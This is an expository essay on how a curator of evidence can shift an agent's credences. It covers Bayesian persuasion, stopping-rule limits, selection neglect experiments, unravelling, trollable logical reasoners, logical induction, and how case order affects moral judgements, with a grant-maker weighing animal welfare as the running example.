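The curator's best choice of design depends on her having a sharp threshold. If she split her budget in proportion to her credence, animal welfare would get 30 per cent of it on average under every design, and the curator would have no reason to prefer one to another. If her giving rose steeply at low credences and then levelled off, any informative study would reduce the expected gift, and the curator would do best to commission no study.

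A film-maker usually knows more than the audience, while someone who commissions a study doesn't yet know its result. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, point out that the mathematics is the same in both cases if the film-maker commits to a rule for what to show before learning the facts. This is a demanding assumption, because a film-maker who has found out that pigs feel no dread, and is free to choose, will want to show the persuasive footage every time instead of three times in seven. If the grant-maker expects this, she learns nothing from the footage and her credence stays at 0.3.

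Her conditional credences can limit the curator further. In the original example, she had credence 0.5 in the moral claim if pigs feel dread and 0.1 if they don't, with even odds on dread. Evidence about dread can't move her credence outside that range. The highest possible chance t of reaching 0.5 is given by 0.5t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.3, so t = 0.5. A perfect study already achieves that, so a clever design doesn't help the curator here. It helped in the other version because her credence could fall all the way to zero.

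### Whether persistence helps

A curator could also release one clip a week and stop as soon as the agent's credence reaches 0.5. This strategy isn't guaranteed to succeed, however long the curator continues. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996) showed that an ordinary Bayesian is safe from this kind of "reasoning to a foregone conclusion".

Let p be her prior in H and q the credence the curator is aiming for, and let Eₙ be the event that she first reaches q at the nth clip. If that happens, her credence in H is at least q, so P(H and Eₙ) ≥ q × P(Eₙ). She can reach q for the first time only once, so we can add these inequalities over every n:

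q × P(she ever reaches q) ≤ P(H, and she reaches q) ≤ P(H) = p.

The chance that she ever reaches q is therefore at most p/q. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the limit is 0.6, so no campaign, however long, can do better than the flawed hormone test.

We can also ask how often a curator could persuade her of something false. When she reaches q, her credence that H is false is at most 1 − q. The probability that she reaches q and H is false is then at most (1 − q)/q times the probability that she reaches q and H is true, which cannot exceed p. Dividing by the prior probability that H is false gives

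P(she ever reaches q | H is false) ≤ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)).

For the grant-maker this limit is 3/7, and the hormone test reaches it. The limit is much lower when the curator aims for higher confidence. If the grant-maker funded only at a confidence of 0.95 or more, a curator could bring her to that level with probability at most 0.32 overall, and at most 0.023 if pigs feel no dread. Requiring more confidence before acting therefore helps protect her against false persuasion, although she would also turn down more good causes. The limit for false claims holds for any onlooker who agrees with her about how the evidence depends on the facts, even one who disagrees about how likely dread is.

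A stopping rule can look suspicious and still be harmless, as a coin example in Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* shows. You know that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and you toss it until heads are ahead. The rule looks suspicious because heads are certain to get ahead sooner or later, but their being ahead isn't always evidence of bias. If heads first go ahead after 50 heads and 49 tails, the evidence favours a fair coin, by more than 200 to 1 if the alternative is a coin that lands heads two times in three. Early stops favour bias only slightly but are more common, so early and late stops balance out.

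The proof of these limits adds up infinitely many probabilities, which requires *countable additivity*. This is the rule that for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. *Finite additivity* is the same rule for finite lists only. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) notes that the theories of Savage and de Finetti, two founders of subjective Bayesianism, require only finite additivity.

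Without the stronger rule, a curator could convince the grant-maker of anything to which she gives some credence. For example, the curator could show her a whole number chosen in one of two ways. If pigs dread pain, the curator tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and shows her the number of tosses, so the number n has probability 1/2ⁿ. If they don't, the curator picks from all the whole numbers without favouring any. In that case she must give each number probability 0, even though she is sure that one will come up. Whichever number she sees had a positive probability only if pigs dread pain, so her credence that they do rises from 0.3 to 1. She can foresee this, and it will happen even if pigs feel no dread. The probabilities of the individual numbers still add up to only 0.3, as the proof requires, but the probability that she sees some number is 1. She might therefore have reason to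 refuse to look at the number, even for free.

Gong and colleagues call credences *deceptive* when they approach certainty in a falsehood, because the agent can't tell this from approaching certainty in a truth. Donors needn't worry about this particular trick, since no physical device can pick a whole number without favouring some over others. But it matters for theory, because anyone who defends Bayesian reasoning on the ground that it cannot lead to a foregone conclusion must also defend countable additivity, which not all Bayesians accept.

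### Ignoring the selection

All these limits assume that the grant-maker allows for how the evidence reached her. If she doesn't, a curator with enough material can move her to almost any credence. Suppose she watches five clips, each twice as likely to look the way it does if pigs dread pain as if they don't (a *likelihood ratio* of 2). Her prior odds are 3 to 7, and five doublings take them to 96 to 7, a credence of about 0.93. That credence is right if the curator made five clips and showed all of them, but badly wrong if the curator made forty and picked five.

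How wrong the viewer is depends on the size of the curator's stock of clips. Suppose each clip has a 2/3 chance of being favourable if pigs dread pain and a 1/3 chance if they don't, and the curator shows five favourable clips whenever the stock contains at least five. The viewer then learns from the film only that the stock contained at least five favourable clips.

| Clips in the stock | Chance of five favourable clips if pigs dread pain | Chance if they do not | Correct credence |
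|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.004 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 40 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.30 |

Every row uses the same clips, and all of them are genuine. With forty clips to choose from, the curator could have made this film regardless of what pigs feel, so it should not change the viewer's beliefs about what they feel at all.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses a coin to show that a listener has to take into account how a speaker chose what to report, as well as the report itself. The coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. Somebody tosses it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. If they had decided in advance to report those three tosses, your credence that the coin favours heads should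 be 8/9. If they were reporting every head, the other seven tosses were tails and your credence should be 1/17.

Evidence can count against the side that presents it. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a set of informal notes, illustrates this with a toy calculation. Arguments for a claim vary in quality, and they are slightly better on average if the claim is true. An advocate presents the best four, each a little better than the typical argument for a true claim. These four favour the claim if the advocate chose them from six arguments (a likelihood ratio of 1.29), but count against it if the advocate chose them from ten (0.40). With ten, the audience can infer that the other six were worse than those presented, which would be surprising if the claim were true. The numbers come from an invented distribution, so the calculation shows only that the effect is possible.

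Facts selected by a partisan can still be evidence, and Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to throw out every unwelcome one. Someone who has followed an argument for years and already knows the best points on their own side can't assume that an opponent's film leaves out others, so they should give its facts their normal weight. To correct for selection, the grant-maker needs some idea of how many observations the curator had to choose from and what rule the curator used. Working out what a sophisticated curator would have shown in every possible case may take more computation than she can manage.

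### Forcing the curator's hand

A sceptical listener can sometimes do better than correct for the selection. Grossman and Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, argued that scepticism can force a curator to disclose everything. Suppose charities receive an audit score from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and may publish it or keep quiet but may not lie. Donors give more the higher they think the score is. If donors assumed that a silent charity had an average score of 3, charities with 4 or 5 would publish. The silent ones would then have 1, 2 or 3, an average of 2, so a charity with 3 would publish as well. The average among silent charities would then fall to 1.5, so a charity with 2 would also publish. Only a charity with 1 would have nothing to gain by publishing, and donors could infer its score from its silence. Economists call this *unravelling*.

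The grant-maker could treat the film the same way. If she knows the stock holds twenty clips and sees five favourable ones, she can assume the other fifteen are unfavourable. Her credence would then fall to about 0.0004. A curator who has eight favourable clips must show all eight, because the grant-maker would count any he left out as unfavourable. She can then work out what the whole stock contains.

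This works only if donors know that the charity has a score. Suppose that half of all charities have never had an audit and can't prove it. Silent charities, audited or not, would then average about 2.6, so those with a score of 1 or 2 can safely hide among the unaudited ones. Scores must also be easy to publish and verify. A documentary maker with a fifty-minute slot, by contrast, has an innocent reason to leave out most of two hundred hours of footage. Donors also have to know which way the charity wants to push them, and the charity has to expect them to be sceptical.

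Unravelling also doesn't protect the grant-maker against the flawed hormone test. It works against a curator who withholds what they know, but the curator who commissioned this test withheld nothing, because they had arranged beforehand not to find out anything more precise. To resist, the grant-maker would have to refuse to act on the test and insist on a better one, which is bargaining rather than updating her credences.

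### How people handle missing evidence

Real listeners often aren't sceptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information before a receiver acted. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were too trusting about what senders had withheld. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and the more a sender expected to gain from silence, the more they tended to withhold. This suggests senders kept quiet because they correctly expected receivers to be too trusting.

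*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) removed the need for receivers to guess a sender's strategy by replacing the sender with a computer and telling everyone its rule. The computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants at the University of Bonn earned money for estimating their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others if there were fewer than three. Someone who had guessed "above" therefore knew that any hidden number was below 100, and was 70 on average.

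In one task, participants whose first number was 150 then saw 110, 150 and 110, with two other numbers hidden. The four visible numbers average 130, but counting each hidden number as 70 lowers the average to 110. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers with two 70s added to the screen, which gave them the same information, and their mean estimate was 109.8. The 74 participants who had to remember the hidden numbers for themselves gave a mean estimate of 119.4, almost halfway between 110 and the 130 they would get by ignoring the hidden numbers.

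Results were similar across all eight tasks. On a scale where 0 is the correct Bayesian estimate and 1 is an estimate that ignores the hidden numbers completely, selection raised average neglect by 0.4 to 0.6. About 60 per cent of participants fitted one extreme or the other, so many people seem to correct for selection either properly or not at all.

Enke then tested whether people couldn't make the correction or never thought of it. When the computer hid numbers at random, so that there was no bias to correct, many participants still just averaged the numbers they could see. Making the visible numbers harder to average increased neglect, even though the hidden number was as easy to infer as before. An on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they could not see cut neglect by about half. These results suggest that the missing evidence often didn't come to mind. They also suggest a simple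 defence for a viewer, which is to ask what the film left out.

It is less clear whether feedback helps people correct for selection. Jin and colleagues found that people were not sceptical enough without repeated feedback, so experience might still correct this. Enke's participants did no better after feedback on six practice tasks, though six may be too few. Neither experiment involved moral questions, and the participants faced simpler problems than a donor does. Enke's participants had also all seen the selection rule and passed a test on it. Few viewers of a documentary know how much footage the director discarded, so I expect them to neglect selection at least as much.

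### When the curator and the agent disagree

So far the curator and the grant-maker have agreed that the chance of dread is 0.3. If they disagree, they also expect different results from the hormone test. A curator with credence 0.9 that pigs dread pain expects a positive result with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 3/7, or about 0.94. That curator expects a perfect study to come out positive with probability 0.9, so the flawed one adds only about 4 percentage points, compared with 30 when the curator's credence was 0.3. Curators who believe what they are promoting therefore have less to gain from a slanted test, and a small loss of reputation might be enough to make them choose a fair one.

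Disagreement can also create opportunities to persuade. Alonso and Câmara describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's value to the bureaucrat's agency may be 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the value he expects. The politician is openly pessimistic about the project, while the bureaucrat is optimistic.

| Value of the project | Politician's credence | Bureaucrat's credence |
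|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

He expects the project's value to be 1.7, and she expects it to be 1.1. She expects a full test to cut his effort to 1.1 on average, so she commissions one that reveals only whether the value is exactly 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, only 1 and 2 remain possible, and he still thinks 2 is five times as likely as 1, so his effort rises to 1.83. She gives the second result a probability of 0.9, so she expects his effort to average 1.8. He gives it a probability of only 0.6, so he expects his effort to average 1.7, the same as before the test.

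The bureaucrat's posterior still averages out to his prior by his own credences, so neither of them breaks the expected-posterior rule. The politician benefits because she thinks he is wrong about which results are likely. Alonso and Câmara show that disagreement doesn't let a curator produce any new patterns of posteriors. But when there are at least three possible states and the agent's action depends on an expected value, as it does here, then for almost any pair of priors a curator with a consistent preference about the action can gain from some test. Both sides must still agree on how likely each result is in each state, so the argument would not apply if the bureaucrat didn't trust the test.

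### Choosing one's own evidence

People often select their own evidence. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that somebody who would like to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists, making the belief more likely while still responding rationally to reasons. Salow argues that this can't work if you know you are doing it. Salow defines an inquiry as biased towards a claim if you should expect it to increase your evidence for the claim on average, which the expected-posterior rule seems to exclude.

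Salow gives the example of a juror who has just heard the prosecution's case. The juror knew that the prosecution would present only damning facts, and these were about as damning as expected, so they should hardly change the juror's confidence that the defendant is guilty. Likewise, a reader who picks up a creationist book expects it to contain some facts that are awkward for evolution. If they turn out to be less awkward than expected, the reader should become more confident in evolution. Fishing for compliments fails for the same reason. The harder you fish, the less a compliment should raise your opinion of yourself and the more its absence should lower it.

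The claim does not rule out every way of influencing your own beliefs. You could print the case for one side in an attractive font and the case against it in an ugly one. This might well change your mind, but by exploiting your irrationality, not by changing your evidence. You could also ask a friend to tell you in a year's time that you are popular, if you can count on forgetting that you asked. Even an unbiased inquiry can serve a wish. Someone who only wants to be 90 per cent sure of being popular can keep asking around and stop when their credence reaches 0.9. If they start at 0.6, their chance of getting there is at most two-thirds. This is the same threshold method that the curator uses, and a person can knowingly use it on themselves.

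Salow's more controversial argument concerns people who can't always tell what their evidence is. On some views of perception, if you see a red wall in good light, your evidence includes the fact that it is red. If you see a white wall under a red lamp, your evidence is only that it looks red, and you can't tell that you lack the stronger evidence. Suppose you ask a friend who knows whether you are popular to paint a white wall red if you are, and to shine a red lamp on it if you aren't. Starting from credence 0.5 that you are popular, you would become certain if you are and stay at 0.5 if you aren't. Your credence after looking would average 0.75, so the inquiry can raise your confidence that you are popular but can't lower it.

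Salow thinks this is absurd, and concludes that your evidence must always establish what your evidence is. A defender of the other view could reply that you might have the extra evidence without it being rational for you to become more confident. Salow answers with more elaborate cases in which, on the same kind of view, you are guaranteed some evidence that you are popular and know that you have received it. Keeping your credence unchanged in those cases would be very odd. Salow admits that his argument has a drawback. It requires denying that seeing a red wall establishes that the wall is red, which is hard to do without sliding into scepticism about the senses.

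The dispute matters for curators because the proof that credence can't rise on average assumed that the grant-maker learns exactly one of several mutually exclusive results and knows which. In the wall example, the two possible pieces of evidence overlap, since "it looks red" is compatible with the wall being red. If Salow's opponents are right about perception, a curator who could arrange what the grant-maker sees in this way could shift her average credence, as well as her chance of crossing a threshold, without telling her anything false.

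## How arguments move a reasoner that cannot foresee their consequences

The friend who compares a kicked dog with a pig in a crate gives the grant-maker no new evidence, such as footage or a study. If the argument is valid, its conclusion already followed from things the grant-maker believed. It may still change her view about pigs, and the theory used so far can't explain why, because it describes an agent that already knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

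### Why a valid argument should be no news

An agent has *logical omniscience* if it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits a 1962 book by the logician Jaakko Hintikka with first identifying this as a problem for formal theories of knowledge. People have limited attention and computers have limited time and memory, so neither is logically omniscient.

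Probability theory has the same problem. If A implies B, then B is true whenever A is, so an agent's credence in B must be at least as high as its credence in A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has never computed the digit ought to have a credence of about 0.1, but the rules of probability don't permit that. They work well for uncertainty that only observation can settle, such as how a coin landed, but not for uncertainty that a person can settle by thinking.

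An ideal Bayesian can't learn anything from a theorem. *Bayesianism in Math* (2021) points out that theorems have probability 1, and conditionalising on something with probability 1 changes no credences. The essay's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when the essay appeared. If the usual axioms settle the question, an ideal Bayesian who accepted them would already have known the answer.

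*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines how hard it is to have coherent credences over a language that can express arithmetic. If the agent must be certain of every arithmetical truth, no formula of arithmetic can define its credences. If its credences only have to respect what is provable, a formula can define them, but no program can compute them. So any reasoner whose credences a program can compute has some that don't respect what follows from its own axioms, and a proof can change them.

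### Halving the odds with true theorems

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, worked out how far a curator could exploit this. A reasoner is *trollable*, in the sense of Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), if someone can drive its credence in an undecided claim up or down at will by showing it selected true theorems. The simplest proof in the post comes mainly from Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*. It makes four assumptions about the reasoner:

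- Its credences are *computable*, so a program could work out any of them.
- They are *propositionally coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability as far as the words "and", "or", "not" and "if" are concerned. A reasoner can manage this without knowing which sentences are theorems.
- They are *weakly non-dogmatic*, meaning that no theorem has credence 0. Otherwise the reasoner could meet a theorem it had no way of conditionalising on.
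- When it learns a theorem, it conditionalises on it and does nothing else.

Suppose the grant-maker meets all four, and let x be any sentence of arithmetic to which she gives a credence strictly between 0 and 1. The curator first looks for a theorem t for which the grant-maker's conditional probability P(t | x) is at most 1/2.

Given x, she must have a credence of 1/2 or less in at least one theorem. Suppose instead that her credence in every theorem were above 1/2. Her credence in every refutable sentence would then be below 1/2, because the negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem. A program that computed her credences could therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by checking whether each credence was above or below 1/2. But logicians have proved that no program that gives an answer for every sentence can do this. (Searching for proofs doesn't work, because the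 search never ends when a sentence is neither provable nor refutable.) The curator can find a theorem with a credence of 1/2 or less by checking the theorems one by one.

The curator then shows her a proof that x implies t. This is true, since t is a theorem and anything implies a theorem, but she hadn't known it. If she began with credence 0.5 in x, and thought t exactly as likely as not given x, her credences change like this:

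| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after learning "x implies t" |
|---|---|---|
| x is true and t is true | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| x is true and t is false | 0.25 | 0 |
| x is false | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The odds of x have fallen from 1:1 to 1:2. They would have fallen further if she had thought t less likely than that. Her new credences meet the same assumptions as her old ones, so the curator can find another theorem and halve the odds again. After five halvings the odds are 1:32, and her credence in x has gone from 0.5 through 0.33, 0.20, 0.11 and 0.06 to 0.03.

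To raise her credence in x again, the curator applies the same reasoning to "not x". Some theorem has a credence of at most 1/2 given that x is false, so its negation, c, has a credence of at least 1/2 given the same condition. Because c is refutable, "c implies x" is also a theorem. Learning it rules out the possibilities where c is true and x is false, which make up at least half of her credence in "not x", so the odds of x at least double. Five doublings bring her back to even odds, and five more take her to 32 to 1, a credence of 0.97. The curator can keep raising and lowering her credence this way, without saying anything false, as long as it is never exactly 0 or 1.

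This is consistent with the limit on persistent curators, who can raise a credence from p to q with probability at most p/q, because that probability is the reasoner's own. Before the first five proofs, the grant-maker's credence that all five implications were true was about 0.52, the most the limit allows for raising "not x" from 0.5 to 0.97. She would have given the return to even odds only a 6 per cent chance of working. But the curator has checked the proofs and knows that both changes are certain to succeed. The limit protects her against a curator who is as ignorant as she is about how things will turn out, but not against one who is better at mathematics.

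She would recover if she noticed that t is itself a theorem. If t seems irrelevant to x, learning t returns her probability for x from 0.33 to 0.5. The curator then needs another theorem that she hasn't recognised, and there is always one available.

Mathematicians have met a similar case in the Banach–Tarski theorem, which shows that, given the axiom of choice, one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Demski suggests that learning this may reduce someone's belief in the axiom. The axiom hasn't changed, but the person now knows that it has a consequence that is hard to believe.

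### Seeing the curator coming

One response is that the grant-maker should allow for the curator's selection, as a viewer should with a documentary. If she expects the curator to bring her evidence against x, that evidence shouldn't move her much when it arrives. Someone suggested this to Demski in discussion, and compared the situation to drawing conclusions about a ball pit from balls that another person has picked out.

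A follow-up post, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (2016), sketches an argument that this fails. Suppose x is neither provable nor refutable, and the curator goes through every theorem of arithmetic in a fixed order, without searching for damaging ones, and shows the grant-maker that x implies each one. She may know exactly what the curator is doing. Each proof multiplies her odds of x by her credence in that theorem, given x and everything she has heard before. These credences may approach 1 as she gets used to the pattern, but that isn't enough to keep the odds from falling towards zero. If the credences were 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, their product after 99 theorems would be 1/100, and it would keep falling.

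The odds could stay above some positive level forever only if she had a positive credence, given x, that all the theorems of arithmetic are true together. A program that drew sentences at random according to her credences would then have a positive chance of writing out a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which is impossible. Having far more computing power than the curator would not protect her.

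It does help her to prove a theorem before the curator presents it, because she then has nothing to update on, provided she didn't choose what to prove by guessing what the curator would say next. But she then depends on the order of her own proofs, and a reasoner that happens to prove theorems in an unlucky order will troll itself. This worried Demski more than hostile outsiders did.

### A reasoner that nobody can troll

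In January 2018 *An Untrollable Mathematician* described Sam Eisenstat's solution. It draws sentences one after another from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence some chance of being drawn, and rejects any that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules of "and", "or" and "not" alone. The reasoner's starting credence in x is the chance that x ever turns up. Demski had used a similar construction before. Eisenstat's idea was to treat the sequence of draws as the sequence of things the reasoner hears.

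So if the seventh thing the grant-maker hears is "x implies t", she conditionalises on the fact that the seventh sentence drawn was "x implies t", and not merely on the claim that x implies t. The difference matters because the eighth sentence drawn might be x itself. If x has a 1 per cent chance of being drawn each time, her credence in x can't fall below 0.01 while x remains open. If "not x" has a 2 per cent chance, her credence in x can't rise above 0.98. Each new implication adds a sentence that would refute x if drawn, such as "not t". But however many implications the curator adds, x still has a 1 per cent chance of being drawn next, before any of the sentences that would refute it.

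Her credences also settle down, and where they settle depends only on which sentences she eventually hears. To see why, take a sentence x that nobody will ever prove or refute. All but a tiny part of the distribution falls on a finite set of sentences, plus others that she will eventually hear decided. Suppose each draw has a 1 per cent chance of producing x and a 0.01 per cent chance of producing something from the leftover part. In an imagined run of draws, x or its negation will then come up before anything from the leftover part more than 99 per cent of the time. The finite set allows only finitely many combinations of true and false, so at some point she has heard everything that will ever rule any of them out. After that, further theorems can hardly affect her credence in x, and we can make the remaining effect as small as we like by choosing a larger finite set. Two curators who present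 the same infinite list of theorems in different orders will therefore leave her with the same credences in the end.

This immunity is real but limited, because a curator who withholds some theorems forever can still affect what she ends up believing. The limits on each credence also give little protection in practice. The chances must add up to 1, so at most a hundred sentences can have a 1 per cent chance each, and for nearly all sentences the limits are very close to 0 and 1. Even limits of 0.01 and 0.98 allow a curator to move her credence across a threshold of 0.5 before her beliefs settle.

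Demski himself complains that a reasoner using this prior learns no deep patterns. Suppose the grant-maker hears that a certain program gives an even number for input 1, input 2, and so on up to a million. Most people would bet heavily on an even number for the next input. But the rules for "and", "or" and "not" don't link these sentences, so on Eisenstat's prior the first million barely change the probability of the next. The grant-maker also keeps treating future announcements as random draws, however obvious it becomes that somebody is choosing them. In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Demski suspected that any solution based on the order of announcements would be either "really dumb" or impossible to compute.

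*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) tried to add some learning. The reasoner samples small programs that each check whether a sequence of sentences obeys some rule. It discards the programs whose rules have been broken by the sentences heard so far, and uses the rest to predict what comes next. The author soon noticed that some good rules can end up rejecting both a sentence and its negation, and that a reasoner that foresees this becomes almost certain that the rule will one day stop holding. The post offers possible repairs but leaves the problem open.

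### Trusting an honest speaker

In March 2020 Demski argued, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, that the difficulty goes beyond any particular prior. The essay considers a listener who hears a speaker. The speaker says only true things but may be choosing which ones. According to Demski, the listener can't have all of the following at once:

- a rich hypothesis space, which includes every rule a program could follow in deciding what to say;
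- trust in the speaker's honesty, so that her credence in a claim is at least as high as her credence that the speaker will sooner or later assert it;
- minimal consistency, which need only mean that her credences in a claim and its negation don't add up to more than 1;
- computable beliefs.

Demski labels this a theorem or conjecture and gives a proof sketch. Its core can be restated using the sorting problem that made trolling possible. Suppose the speaker recites the theorems of arithmetic in a fixed order. The listener's hypothesis space is rich, so she gives this rule positive credence from the start. Every announcement fits it, and she discards rival rules when their predictions fail. After finitely many announcements, her credence that the speaker will recite every theorem passes 0.9. Trust then requires her to have a credence above 0.9 in every theorem, including those she hasn't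 heard, and consistency requires a credence below 0.1 in every refutable sentence. If her beliefs were computable, a program could use them to sort theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do.

This is a problem for the advice to ask how a speaker chose what to say. The advice is sound for footage of pigs, because the grant-maker can list the ways a director might select clips. But when the claims have unlimited logical consequences, she can't consider every possible selection rule, trust the speaker and stay consistent all at once, unless she can also do what no computer can. Eisenstat's prior avoids this by giving up the rich hypothesis space. It contains only the hypothesis that announcements are random, which is usually wrong.

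### Letting a market set the credences

*Logical Induction* offers another way out, a method that requires no theory of the speaker. The reasoner has a *deductive process*, a list of established sentences that grows every day. Its credences are prices in an imaginary market. A share in x pays a dollar if x is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a credence of 0.3. The traders are computer programs that use past and present prices to decide what to buy and sell. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose running time grows at a reasonable (polynomial) rate can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that meets this condition.

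A curator can't troll a logical inductor for ever. Suppose one could repeatedly push the price of x below 40 cents and then above 60 cents. A simple trader could buy one share whenever the price was below 40 and sell it whenever the price was above 60, making at least 20 cents each time and never having more than 40 cents at stake. If the swings never stopped, the trader's profits would be unlimited. The condition forbids that, so the swings must die out. *Radical Probabilism* uses the same bet to argue that any rational agent must eventually settle down, although no single change of mind is irrational in itself.

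When a curator proves a sentence to a logical inductor, the sentence goes on the list. The inductor doesn't need to model why the curator proved this theorem today rather than another. Traders holding shares that the new sentence makes worthless lose money, and traders who predicted it gain. The same mechanism can handle a source whose reports don't go straight on the list, such as a program that may or may not print correct answers. Traders who bet on its answers make money if the answers turn out to be correct, so prices come to reflect the program's record without anyone modelling how it works.

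A logical inductor avoids Demski's impossibility argument because it may badly underrate many theorems on any particular day. In the published construction, each day's beliefs form a finite table, and any sentence not yet in the table has a price of zero. The reasoner can expect its source to keep listing truths without yet giving each one a high price, as long as it eventually does. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives an example where such provisional credences would be useful, in which a program must estimate whether another program will cooperate with it before proving anything either way.

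The guarantees offer rather weak protection against curators. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is impractical, and that its good properties hold only in the limit or after a time for which they have poor bounds. A curator working to a short deadline may need to shift the reasoner's credence only once, before then. The condition also requires the price of an undecidable sentence to converge, but not to any particular value, so two logical inductors can both satisfy it and end up with different credences. A record of truthfulness also offers little protection against selection, since a curator can report only true things for years and still choose which ones to include.

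### From theorems to moral principles

The grant-maker is choosing between the view that animal suffering matters as much as equal human suffering (the equal view) and the view that it doesn't matter at all. Her credence in the equal view is 0.3, so its odds are 3 to 7. A curator who wants the money to go to people might show her that, on the equal view, being killed by a lion is as bad for a zebra as a similar death would be for a person, and that we therefore have a strong reason to interfere with wild predators. She had thought this no more likely than not, even if the equal view were true, so learning that the view implies it halves the equal view's odds.

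A rival curator can do the same to the humans-only view. If animal suffering doesn't matter, there is nothing wrong with burning a cat alive as long as no person minds. She had vaguely assumed that someone who held this view could still condemn that. Suppose each curator has two such implications, and each one halves the odds of the view it counts against.

| Implications she has heard | Odds of the equal view | Credence | Grant goes to |
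|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 7 | 0.30 | People |
| Two against the equal view | 3 to 28 | 0.10 | People |
| Two against the humans-only view | 12 to 7 | 0.63 | Animals |
| All four | 3 to 7 | 0.30 | People |

Nobody has told her anything false or given her any new fact about animals. Nor has she made a mistake, since a view with an unacceptable consequence is less likely to be right. She might instead accept the consequence. Learning that x implies t lowers her credence in x but raises her credence in t, so she may become somewhat more inclined to protect zebras. The friend's argument about the dog and the pig persuades her in this second way, by starting from a judgement she is sure of and deriving one she wasn't sure of.

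The last row of the table shows that once she has heard all four implications, their order makes no difference, because conditionalising on the same set of sentences always gives the same result. If a moral view had only a few surprising implications, her best defence would be to hear them all before deciding. A curator of theorems can keep going for ever only because arithmetic always has more consequences that the reasoner has not foreseen.

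The theorems are about mathematical sentences, so applying them to values requires two assumptions. The first is that an agent has credences in moral principles and conditionalises on their implications, which excludes any agent whose values aren't beliefs of any kind. The second is that every serious principle has an endless supply of implications that the agent hasn't foreseen and finds hard to believe. This assumption is weaker than the first. In arithmetic, the supply is guaranteed because no algorithm can separate theorems from refutable sentences, but nothing comparable guarantees it in ethics. Moral philosophers have been good at finding awkward consequences of one another's theories, but this doesn't show that they could always find more.

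Garrabrant's proof never uses the content of x, so there is a way to recover the guarantee, though it isn't very convincing. If the grant-maker's credences cover both arithmetic and ethics and meet the same assumptions, x can be the equal view itself. The curator can then lower her credence in it by proving that if animal suffering matters equally, some obscure theorem about whole numbers is true. The mathematics is correct, but no reasonable person would give up the equal view for this reason. She would see that the theorem has nothing to do with animals and is true anyway, and return to 0.3. People seem to have some sense of which implications are relevant to a principle, and the four assumptions leave it out.

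How much a curator could do with relevant implications depends on how quickly the reasoner learns to expect them. After hearing about the zebras, she may be less surprised that the equal view has implications for field mice killed at harvest. If her credences in successive implications, given the view, were 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, an endless series of them would only halve the view's odds. With the slower sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the odds would fall to zero. Experiments on how arguments change moral judgements could test which sequence better describes real people.

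If a mathematical claim x is provable, somebody may eventually prove it, and then the reasoner's credence goes to 1 and no curator can move it again. There is no agreed equivalent of proof for a moral principle, so a curator with a large enough supply of implications might be able to keep shifting her credence in it indefinitely.

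## How case order and argument change people's moral judgements

The grant-maker conditionalises, so the order in which she heard the four implications made no difference to her final view. Order often does affect people's moral judgements, and training in moral philosophy doesn't seem to prevent this.

### Order effects in philosophers

Philosophers often test moral principles on a pair of cases about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, you can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into its path. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order of such cases for professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Those who saw Push first tended to condemn it, and then to condemn Switch about as strongly.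 Those who saw Switch first were more likely to accept it but still condemned Push, so only about half rated the two alike.

The effect was about as large in philosophers as in everyone else. Earlier experiments had mostly tested lay people. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, explains that defenders of philosophical method could therefore reply that experts would do better.

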